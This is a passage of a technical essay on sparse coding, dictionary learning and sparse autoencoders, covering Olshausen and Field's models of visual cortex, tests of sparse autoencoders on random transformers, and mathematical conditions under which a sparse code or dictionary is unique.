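# What structured sparse coding from signal processing and neuroscience offers interpretability

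## Sparse coding, dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding methods write a data vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large set. Statisticians, signal-processing engineers and neuroscientists developed them for tasks such as selecting variables in a regression, cleaning up noisy images and modelling the visual cortex. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, have used them to break a network's activity into parts that a person can name. Most of that work treats the parts as unrelated to one another. The older fields also developed versions in which the parts form groups, compete, form trees or lie on a map, and they proved theorems about when a decomposition is unique. It is far from settled how much of this holds for neural networks, because the theorems depend on conditions that network activity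 may not meet.

### The model and its two penalties

A layer of a neural network turns each input token (a word or a piece of one) or image patch into a list of d numbers, the activation x. Sparse coding models it as

x ≈ Dz.

The dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a direction in activation space, usually scaled to length one. The code z holds one coefficient per atom, most of them zero, and the positions of the nonzero coefficients form the support. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions (m > d) is overcomplete. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses 4,096 atoms for 768-dimensional activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, with 40 nonzero coefficients per activation.

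If the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary span the space, x = Dz has infinitely many solutions, and sparse coding uses sparsity to choose among them. The direct way is to find the z that minimizes ‖x − Dz‖ subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ k, where the ℓ0 count ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients. If the atoms were mutually perpendicular, this would only require taking the inner product of x with every atom and keeping the k largest in magnitude. But the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary can't all be perpendicular, and for general dictionaries the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always solves it.

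The usual way round this replaces the count with the ℓ1 norm ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients:

minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Statisticians call this the lasso and signal processors call it basis pursuit denoising. It is a convex problem that standard algorithms can solve. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) use a single coefficient z to explain why the solutions contain exact zeros. Suppose the best fit to the data without a penalty is z = β, and the penalty is λ|z|. The penalty pulls z towards zero with constant force λ, however small z already is, so the solution is exactly zero whenever β is between −λ and λ. A squared penalty (λ/2)z² pulls more weakly as z shrinks, and its solution β/(1 + λ) is zero only when β is. The constant pull also makes nonzero coefficients too small in magnitude by λ, which is known as shrinkage.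 When atoms overlap, raising λ occasionally makes the code denser instead of sparser.

For example, take three atoms in the plane: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The point (1, 1) equals a₁ + a₂, a code with two active atoms and an ℓ1 norm of 2. It also equals √2·a₃, a code with one active atom and an ℓ1 norm of about 1.41. Penalising either the number of active atoms or the ℓ1 norm therefore favours the diagonal atom, a₃. This is the correct choice if the data contain a diagonal feature, but if they contain only a horizontal and a vertical feature that happened to occur together, the sparsest code uses an atom that matches no real feature.

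The point (2, 1) is not a multiple of any single atom, but three pairs of atoms produce it: 2a₁ + a₂, a₁ + √2·a₃, and 2√2·a₃ − a₂. All three have an ℓ0 count of two, so that count cannot distinguish them. Their ℓ1 norms are 3, 2.41 and 3.83, so the ℓ1 penalty is smallest for a₁ with a₃.

### Learning the dictionary

Sparse coding in the narrow sense means finding z for a given x and a known D, as we have done so far. Engineers long designed their dictionaries by hand, and wavelets are the best-known example. Dictionary learning also finds D, by minimising the same objective over the dictionary and the codes of many samples together. Olshausen and Field introduced this in 1996 with small patches of natural images. The atoms need a limit on their length, because otherwise they could grow longer and the coefficients shrink until the penalty had no effect.

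The standard procedure alternates between solving for every code with D fixed and updating D with the codes fixed. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for neural activations. With the ℓ1 penalty, each step is a convex problem, but the joint problem is not convex, so the procedure can settle on a suboptimal dictionary.

### Why apply this to activations

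It is hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Two ideas explain why a sparse dictionary might be easier to interpret than individual neurons.

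The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature (a property of the input, such as "this is French") as a direction, and that an activation is roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. This is x ≈ Dz, with the network's own features as atoms. To illustrate the additivity, Klindt and colleagues summed a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum closely matched the activation for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was clearly better than the baseline in activation space but no better in raw pixels. This is suggestive, but ten examples are little evidence about the thousands of features a dictionary is meant to hold. They also cite a theorem that optimally trained classifiers linearly represent the variables behind their data, but it assumes as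 many dimensions as variables, which excludes the overcomplete case.

The second idea, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap and reading one feature picks up interference from others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*: two features, each on with probability p independently of the other, share one dimension as x = f₁ − f₂. Reading the positive part of x as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ fails only when both are on, which happens with probability p². At p = 1%, this method recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Sparsity therefore lets features share a dimension with little interference, but separating them requires a nonlinear method. Principal component analysis,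 the standard linear tool, also returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is fewer than the number of features.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes also makes neurons polysemantic.

Researchers also used this approach before it became popular. Klindt and colleagues recount that Faruqui and others applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2015. People asked to spot the odd word out in a list were right 57% of the time when the lists came from the raw vectors and 71% when they came from the sparse codes.

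### The sparse autoencoder

Solving an optimisation problem for each of hundreds of millions of activations is expensive. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces it with a fixed function, an amortised encoder, that computes the code in one pass:

z = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix W, adds an offset b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder reconstructs the activation as x̂, a linear combination of the atoms weighted by z. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping z sparse. One coordinate of z, together with its atom, is called a latent rather than a feature because it may not correspond to a feature that the network represents.

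The designs differ mainly in σ, and the three atoms above can illustrate how. If the encoder uses the atoms as its weights, which is a common starting point for training, their scores at the point (1, 1) are 1, 1 and 1.41.

- ReLU keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, and an ℓ1 term in the training loss supplies the sparsity. With no offset all three latents fire and the reconstruction is (2, 2), twice too large. An offset of −1 silences the first two but cuts the third to 0.41, which is shrinkage again.
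- TopK keeps the k largest scores and drops the rest, with no penalty needed. With k = 1 it leaves 1.41 on the diagonal atom, which is exact.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and passes scores above it unchanged. A threshold of 1.2 also gives the exact code here, and the number of active latents can vary from input to input.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested TopK with 128 active latents on GPT-4 activations. For the same reconstruction error, TopK harmed the language model's predictions less than other rules did. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*. Its jump has no useful gradient, so they train with an approximate one. This lets them penalise the ℓ0 count directly, which avoids shrinkage.

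None of the three rules removes the weakness of a single pass. At the point (2, 1), TopK with k = 2 selects a₁ and a₃, the same pair as the ℓ1 penalty, but gives them coefficients of 2 and 2.12 instead of the correct 1 and 1.41. The two atoms overlap, so each score counts part of what belongs to the other. An iterative solver would subtract the overlap. Training can adjust W, but one matrix has to serve every combination of atoms. According to Shi and colleagues, the designers of an earlier SAE variant argued for accepting this limit because the network itself has only simple operations for reading its features, and so might be unable to use a code that needs an iterative solver. The designers did not test this argument.

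### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When two SAEs trained on the same activations disagree, the fault can lie in three places.

A signal can have more than one sparse code even when the dictionary is known. The point (2, 1), for example, had three two-atom codes in the same dictionary. Theorems rule this out when the atoms differ enough, but Mairal and colleagues warn that learned dictionaries tend to have strongly correlated atoms. They advise caution in treating a signal's code as the only one.

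A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to the order and signs of its atoms, which never matter. The dictionary would not be identifiable if the features behind a₁ and a₂ only ever occurred together at equal strength. Every point would then lie on the diagonal, a₃ alone would explain them all, and no method could recover a₁ and a₂. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that even noiseless data determine the dictionary only under strong assumptions.

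Even when there is a unique best answer, training may not reach it, or the encoder may be unable to express it. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reported an early, encouraging test. On artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions, a plain ReLU autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty recovered the true directions almost completely. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder still reconstructed the data well but recovered the wrong directions. The results on a small language model looked different enough from those on artificial data that Conjecture called for more experiments.

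Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different atoms on some inputs. Two training runs could learn the same atoms of such a dictionary and still differ in which atoms they identify in a given activation.

They trained pairs of SAEs from different random starts, matched their atoms, and computed two scores: the average cosine between matched atoms, and the overlap of the supports (latents active in both codes, divided by latents active in either). On artificial data with 4,096 true atoms, a TopK SAE scored 0.61 on cosine and 0.11 on overlap. These scores were low partly because the true coefficients took both signs, while TopK SAEs allow only positive ones. A version that allows negative coefficients raised the cosine to 0.94, but the overlap was still only 0.49. A conventional greedy solver,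 given the same learned dictionaries, raised the overlap to 0.91. The dictionaries and their best codes were therefore nearly the same, and most of the remaining disagreement came from the one-pass encoder. An encoder with five steps, trained together with a term that keeps co-active atoms distinct, raised the overlap to 0.997.

The repair did not work on Pythia-160M. The TopK SAE had a cosine of 0.81 and an overlap of 0.40. The five-step version reconstructed better than any other model tested, but its overlap was slightly lower, at 0.38. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, the third question. They may be right, but the same numbers would appear if real activations had many equally good sparse codes, and low reconstruction error is consistent with both explanations.

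### Sparsity with structure

If several codes fit the data, one remedy is to add assumptions about which are plausible. The ℓ0 count and the ℓ1 norm are forms of flat sparsity, which treats every coefficient separately. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (Bach, Mairal and colleagues, 2011) describes them as oblivious to the pattern of nonzeros. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible supports, and flat sparsity does not distinguish among them. Structured sparsity uses a penalty that depends on which coefficients are nonzero together, so two codes with the same values in different positions can receive different penalties.

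Replacing the ℓ1 penalty with a group penalty can change which code is selected. A group penalty adds up the Euclidean length of the coefficients in each group. In the (2, 1) example, if a₁ and a₂ form one group and a₃ forms another, the code 2a₁ + a₂ has a penalty of √5 ≈ 2.24. The code selected under ℓ1, a₁ + √2·a₃, has a penalty of 2.41. The group penalty therefore selects the horizontal and vertical atoms, even though the data and dictionary are the same.

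Four kinds of structure recur in the literature:

- Group sparsity selects or drops whole blocks of atoms together.
- Exclusive sparsity makes the atoms within a group compete, so that few of them are active at once.
- Tree sparsity lets an atom be active only if all its ancestors in a hierarchy are active.
- Topographic sparsity places the atoms on a grid and favours supports in which neighbours are active together.

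In most of Bach and colleagues' examples, the structure is known beforehand, as with neighbouring pixels or the order of measurements along a genome. The structure of an SAE's latents is not known beforehand, so using a structured penalty on network activations requires guessing the structure or learning it along with the dictionary. A wrong grouping would settle cases like (2, 1) just as firmly as a right one.

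## Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of natural images

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive input from the eyes. Each responds to a particular pattern of light at a particular place, called its receptive field. These fields are localised (covering a small region), oriented (resembling a bar or an edge at some angle) and bandpass (responding only to detail of a certain fineness). Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), showed that sparse coding of photographs produces atoms with all three properties. Here x is a small patch of a photograph, with one number per pixel, and each atom is a small picture.

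Earlier work had tried principal component analysis, but its components spread over the whole patch, and most don't resemble any known receptive field. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it can't detect the alignment of many spatial frequencies at one place that forms an edge. Noise with the same amplitude spectrum as natural images but random phases lacks this alignment, yet its principal components look identical to those of natural images. So although the slanted stripes in the first few components may look like edge detectors, they aren't evidence that the method has found edges.

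### The objective and the learning rule

Up to a constant factor, Olshausen and Field minimised

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the images and S is a function that makes it cheaper to concentrate activity in a few coefficients than to spread it over many. They tried |x|, which is the ℓ1 penalty, as well as log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and all three gave similar atoms. The dictionary they published came from log(1 + x²). Its pull on a coefficient fades away as the coefficient shrinks, so the codes contain many values near zero but few exact zeros, unlike those of the lasso. S also has a probabilistic reading, as the negative logarithm of a prior, the distribution that the model assumes for each coefficient before it sees the patch. The ℓ1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution.

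To find the code of a patch, the coefficients follow the equation

dzᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼzⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(zᵢ/σ)

until they stop changing. Here bᵢ is the inner product of atom i with the patch, and Cᵢⱼ is the inner product of atoms i and j. This is gradient descent on the cost with the dictionary fixed. The dictionary then changes by

Δdᵢ = η⟨zᵢ(x − Dz)⟩,

where dᵢ is atom i, η is a small step size and the brackets denote an average over patches. Each atom moves towards the error that remained while it was active, in proportion to its coefficient. Olshausen and Field also adjusted the atoms' lengths so that every coefficient kept the same variance.

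Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images made from known parts: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping Gabor functions (gratings under a bell-shaped window). It recovered the parts each time. They then used patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Natural images have most of their power at coarse scales, which would dominate the squared error, so a whitening filter boosted finer detail. The filter also removed the finest detail, which carries artefacts of the pixel grid. They trained 192 atoms on about 400,000 presentations. This is fewer atoms than the 256 pixels in a patch, although the preprocessing also left the patches with fewer than 256 effective dimensions.

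Almost all of the learned atoms were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale. Training also made the code sparser, raising its kurtosis from 7.0 with random atoms to 20. Kurtosis measures how peaked and long-tailed a distribution is, and equals zero for a Gaussian. Even the random atoms gave a sparse code, because the penalty makes coefficients sparse whatever the dictionary. A sparse code is therefore weak evidence that the atoms fit the data.

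### Explaining away

The middle term of the inference equation, −Σⱼ Cᵢⱼzⱼ, makes the atoms compete. An active atom j lowers the coefficient of atom i in proportion to its own activity and to the overlap between the two, so perpendicular atoms do not affect each other. In probability theory, this competition is called explaining away. Once one cause accounts for the evidence, other possible causes become less likely.

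The three atoms of the previous section, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2, show the effect at the point (2, 1). Their inner products with the point are 2, 1 and 2.12, and a₃ overlaps each of the others by 0.71. With a very small ℓ1 penalty the equation settles, to a close approximation, where

- a₁ has the coefficient 2 − 0.71 × 1.41 = 1,
- a₃ has the coefficient 2.12 − 0.71 × 1 = 1.41,
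- a₂ has the coefficient 1 − 0.71 × 1.41 = 0.

The atom a₂ matches the point fairly well on its own, but its coefficient is zero because a₃ already accounts for everything a₂ would have contributed. An SAE's one-pass encoder has no term to correct for this overlap, which is why TopK made both coefficients too large.

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field pointed out that when atoms overlap, sparse coding uses only those needed to represent a given image, so a unit's response is no longer a linear function of the image. They proposed this as a possible explanation for the weak nonlinearities that physiologists observe in simple cells.

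### From similar filters to a theory of V1

Olshausen and Field concluded in 1996 that two aims, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. In the title of their 1997 paper, they asked whether V1 uses this strategy. Concluding from the filters that it does requires three assumptions, each of which has some problems: that the filters closely match real cells, that other objectives would not produce the same match, and that neurons could carry out the computation.

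The first comparison with recorded cells used averages. The learned atoms had a mean bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Simple cells have a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as they are wide. Olshausen and Field called this reasonably similar, and I agree, given how few ingredients the model has. Later researchers compared the whole spread of shapes, which averages hide. They fitted a Gabor function, a grating under a Gaussian window, to each receptive field and measured the window's length and width in cycles of the grating. The fields recorded in macaques, ferrets and mice were more diverse than sparse coding or its relatives had predicted. In particular, the early models did not predict the round, blob-like fields that many simple cells have.

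Changing the prior can produce these missing shapes. Rehn and Sommer (2007) used an ℓ0 penalty, and their network learned blob-like fields along with the usual edges, reproducing the variety seen in macaques. So the three penalties of 1996 gave similar results partly because of which ones Olshausen and Field happened to try. Dictionary size also matters, since Olshausen reported in 2013 that new shapes appear as dictionaries approach ten times overcomplete. These results may be progress towards the right model of V1, but fitting the blobs gives the theory less support because whether it produces them depends on settings that nobody has measured in the brain.

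Sparse coding is also probably not the only method that produces such filters. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, used independent component analysis (ICA), which fits a matrix W to make the outputs Wx as statistically independent as possible. They trained it on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes of trees and leaves, and most of the 144 resulting filters were localised and oriented. The filters' outputs had a kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components. This confirmation is only partly independent because, as Bell and Sejnowski point out, their version of ICA assumes long-tailed outputs and so has a built-in preference for sparsity.

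Part of the result depended on preprocessing. Bell and Sejnowski obtained atoms that looked like edges running across the whole patch when they used their own images. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's filtered images, the atoms became localised and covered several scales, much like those Olshausen and Field found in 1996.

An objective that does not include sparsity can also produce similar filters. Hurri and Hyvärinen looked for filters whose responses to natural video change slowly over time. Hyvärinen reports in *Publications by topic* that they found the same kind of receptive field as ICA and sparse coding. The successful methods all go beyond pairwise correlations and take natural images as input. The resemblance to V1 is therefore good evidence that simple cells suit the statistics of natural scenes, but much weaker evidence about which objective, if any, the cortex optimizes.

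Explaining away would distinguish sparse coding from ICA better than the shape of the filters does. Sparse coding predicts that a unit responds less when an overlapping unit describes the image better. ICA predicts no such suppression because it computes each output with a fixed linear filter.

Olshausen and Field note that a network with local connections can run both of their equations, which suggests that neurons could too. Critics reply that the learning rule requires the total reconstruction error, which depends on every active unit, so each synapse would need information about the receptive fields of many other neurons, often distant ones. Networks with strictly local rules have since learned similar fields, so the objection applies more to the 1996 algorithm than to sparse coding in general.

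Even a perfect account of simple cells would leave much of V1 unexplained. In their 1996 paper, Olshausen and Field named direction selectivity and the nonlinear responses of complex cells as open problems. Later models that group atoms into subspaces or arrange them on a map addressed the second problem. Olshausen's *Publications* lists a later chapter by the pair titled "What is the other 85% of V1 doing".

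### The same inference for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers make a similar inference. They train an SAE on a network's activations, find latents that respond to recognisable things such as legal terms, and conclude that the network represents those things. As with V1, the latents support this conclusion only if we would expect them to look different when it is false. Dorrell (2026) warns in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that dictionary learning results reflect the assumptions built into the method as well as the network's behaviour.

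Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this directly by training SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained version of each model with three random ones:

- the model at initialisation, before any training;
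- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) left in place.

As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with fresh random vectors, so a repeated token got a different vector each time. They used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as dimensions, and trained each on 100 million tokens.

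Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE automatically. One language model read examples of text that activated a latent and wrote an explanation. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activate the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The pattern held when they varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs, and when they trained some SAEs on a billion tokens.

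The scores differed somewhat between trained and random versions of the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as models grew. This fits a finding by Bricken and colleagues, cited by Heap and colleagues, that such scores differ between trained and random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs because its meaningful units, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input.

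A random network can pass this sparsity on. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of atoms, x = Dz. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z with different atoms. A full network is not linear, but in simulations a small random network with a nonlinearity also kept the sparse structure, and it seemed to add sparse structure even when the input was Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the results for transformers.

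The latents themselves differed between the random and trained models. In the random models, most responded to one word or a few, such as "small", "tasks" or "trainers", in late layers as well as early ones. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Some of these still had explanations that scored well, a combination not found in the random models. For example, one latent in the eighth layer responded to phrases about economic development.

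Sparse coding finds edges because photographs contain edges, and an SAE can likewise find words because text contains them. A latent for "small" in a random transformer correctly tracks a word that is present in the input and the activations, but we can't infer from it that the network has learned or uses that word. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction. They do not deny that SAEs find more in trained models, only that a high average score shows it.

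In a complementary test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. With Gemma-2-2B and a variant of TopK, ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 for interpretability, and SAEs whose atoms had to stay close to their random starting directions scored 0.88. On a test of how well single latents pick out concepts such as sentiment, an SAE with fixed random atoms matched the ordinary one at 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since among 73,728 some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

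The near-equality in interpretability is less damaging than it sounds, because atoms kept "close" to their starting directions still had plenty of room to learn. "Close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Completely fixed random atoms did clearly worse than learned ones on reconstruction and editing, although concept detection did not separate them. In one comparison, the fixed atoms explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for an ordinary SAE and 79% for the loosely constrained one. In a test of editing single facts by changing latents, they scored 0.57 to 0.62, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74.

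Artificial data allow a stricter check because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more frequent than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent. Olshausen and Field's artificial tests, and Conjecture's with twice as many features as dimensions, were much easier.

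## When the sparse code of an activation is unique

Suppose we know the dictionary D, and an activation x equals Dz exactly, where the code z has k active atoms. The code is unique if no other code with k or fewer active atoms gives the same x. Signal processing researchers have proved several conditions for uniqueness, each of which limits how much the atoms may overlap.

### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, meaning a set in which one atom is a weighted sum of the others. If two codes z and z′ give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, so the atoms on which they differ are linearly dependent. Two codes with k active atoms each involve at most 2k atoms together, so a spark above 2k rules out a second such code. If the spark is 2k or less, some activation has two such codes.

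The earlier atoms a₁ (horizontal), a₂ (vertical) and a₃ (diagonal) have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but all three are dependent. One-atom codes are therefore unique, but two-atom codes may not be, which is why the point (2, 1) has three two-atom codes.

In 768 dimensions, any 769 vectors are linearly dependent, and random atoms almost surely have a spark of exactly 769. Codes with up to 384 active atoms are then unique, so an SAE with 40 active atoms would be well within the limit if its dictionary had the same spark. But computing the spark of a learned dictionary is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach et al., 2025) notes. Spark also doesn't measure how close atoms are to being dependent. Two nearly identical atoms can be linearly independent, yet even a slight reconstruction error makes them interchangeable.

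### Coherence and the Welch bound

Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. It is easy to compute, and it limits how small the spark can be. Suppose n atoms have a weighted sum of zero, and take the inner product of that sum with the atom whose weight is largest. The other n − 1 terms have to cancel this weight, and each contributes at most μ times as much. Hence (n − 1)μ ≥ 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Codes are therefore unique whenever

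k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The same condition ensures that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the code. This greedy algorithm picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the activation, fits the coefficients of all atoms picked so far, subtracts the fit from the activation and repeats on the remainder. If the largest coefficient has size 1, its atom's absolute inner product is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because the other active atoms reduce it by at most μ each. For an inactive atom, it is at most kμ. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when the condition holds, so the algorithm never picks a wrong atom. Minimising the ℓ1 norm also finds the code under this condition.

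Wang and colleagues give a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, but it ensures only that any k atoms are linearly independent. The three atoms in the plane have μ = 0.71 and satisfy this condition for k = 2, but two-atom codes in that dictionary are not unique.

An overcomplete dictionary can't have a coherence of zero, and the Welch bound gives the smallest possible value. The squared inner products among m unit vectors in d dimensions, including each vector with itself, add up to at least m²/d. The m products of atoms with themselves account for m of this total, and the other pairs have to share the rest. The largest cosine is at least as big as the root mean square, so

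μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on mutual coherence is 0.0325. The condition then becomes k < 15.9, so it guarantees a unique code for at most 15 active atoms, even if the dictionary is perfectly arranged. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained use 40.

Actual dictionaries do worse than this ideal. Among the roughly 8.4 million pairs formed by 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest has a cosine of about 0.19, so the guarantee covers up to three active atoms. If even one pair of learned atoms has a cosine of one third or more, the guarantee covers only one active atom.

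Codes with 40 atoms can still be unique. The argument assumes the worst case, where every overlap is as large as the largest one and all of them add up in the most harmful way. For most supports, the overlaps are smaller and partly cancel. In Nelson and colleagues' artificial data, the true atoms were random directions of the same number and dimension as here, with 40 active at a time, and two runs of their best model still agreed almost completely on which atoms were active. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found that recovery on artificial data starts to work at around d = 2k ln(m/k), which is 370 dimensions here, about half of the 768 available.

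Knowing more about which supports occur can also improve the uniqueness guarantee. In a convolutional dictionary, each atom is a small pattern that can appear at any position. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, note that uniqueness then depends on how many coefficients are active within one local window rather than in total. Similar conditions exist for blocks of atoms.

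### Restricted isometry and noise

Real SAEs leave a reconstruction error, so it matters whether two codes that fit almost equally well must also be close to each other. Restricted isometry addresses this. A dictionary has the property for s atoms, with constant δₛ, if

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

for every code with at most s active atoms. In other words, any s atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular.

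If δ₂ₖ is below 1, D can't map the difference between two distinct k-atom codes to zero, so exact k-atom codes are unique. If two k-atom codes each reconstruct x with error at most ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, and the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ) apart. Finding such a code efficiently requires a stronger condition. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) recounts a classical theorem that ℓ1 minimisation recovers the code stably if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

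Random dictionaries satisfy such conditions once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k), but whether a given d is large enough depends on the constant. With 40 active atoms, the condition concerns sets of 80. For a typical set of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest value of ‖Dz‖²/‖z‖² is about (1 + √(80/768))² ≈ 1.75. So δ₈₀ is at least about 0.75, and the theorem does not apply even to a random dictionary of this size. As with coherence, recovery works in practice far outside the range the theorem covers.

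The size of the reconstruction error is a more serious obstacle. Nelson and colleagues scaled activations from the language model Pythia-160M to length one, and their TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166, which makes the error vector about 0.41 long. Even for perfectly conditioned atoms, the stability bound allows two codes with this error to be 0.82 apart, which is nearly the length of the codes. At current levels of reconstruction error, a good dictionary alone does not guarantee that a code is close to unique.

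### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues ask whether two independent training runs, each with unlimited data, would produce the same atoms and codes. This question does not require knowing any true features. They allow for reordering the atoms and flipping their signs, and call a model nearly identifiable if the remaining differences are small.

Their first theorem shows that sharing a dictionary does not guarantee the same sparse codes. They take k perpendicular atoms, add two more in the plane spanned by the last two of them, and place all remaining atoms anywhere in the space that the first k span. Any reconstruction can then use either the original pair or the added pair for its component in that plane, so every continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative with different supports.

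The construction is extreme, because it puts all 4,096 atoms in a space of only 40 dimensions. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of ambiguity is well known in sparse coding. But four atoms in one plane are enough to cause the ambiguity, and a learned dictionary could contain such a group without being degenerate elsewhere.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which both the atoms and the codes do agree. Checking restricted isometry on every set of 80 atoms is hopeless, so they require it only where the data need it, on the combined supports of pairs of inputs that actually occur. The main assumptions about the two SAEs are:

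- Restricted isometry holds, with a constant δ below 1, on the union of any two observed supports.
- For every atom, some two observed supports share that atom and no other.
- Among inputs with the same support, the coefficients fill out a k-dimensional region instead of a thinner set.
- The reconstruction error is below a fixed bound on every input.

The atoms and codes of the two SAEs then match after reordering and sign flips, and the remaining mismatch shrinks in proportion to the reconstruction error. The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the activations, and the shared atoms may still not be the network's own features.

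The second assumption excludes strict hierarchies. If an atom for "dog" is never active without one for "animal", any two supports that share "dog" also share "animal". Nelson and colleagues revised the third assumption after publication, when they formalised the core of the proofs in the proof checker Lean with the help of an AI model and found the original version too weak. The conclusion still holds under the revised assumption, but the constants are very small. This is because the proof must allow for the second SAE spreading the inputs with one support across all the supports it could use, of which there are more than 10⁹⁶ with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. The permitted error is then below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of an activation's length. A real SAE presumably uses far fewer supports, which would permit a much larger error, but the theorem is still not a guarantee for a trained model. It is useful because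 it identifies the properties that could make codes agree, some of which Nelson and colleagues then tried to improve.

### What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

A unique code is of little use if the encoder can't find it. The amortisation gap is how far an encoder's code falls short of the best sparse code for the same activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code every time.

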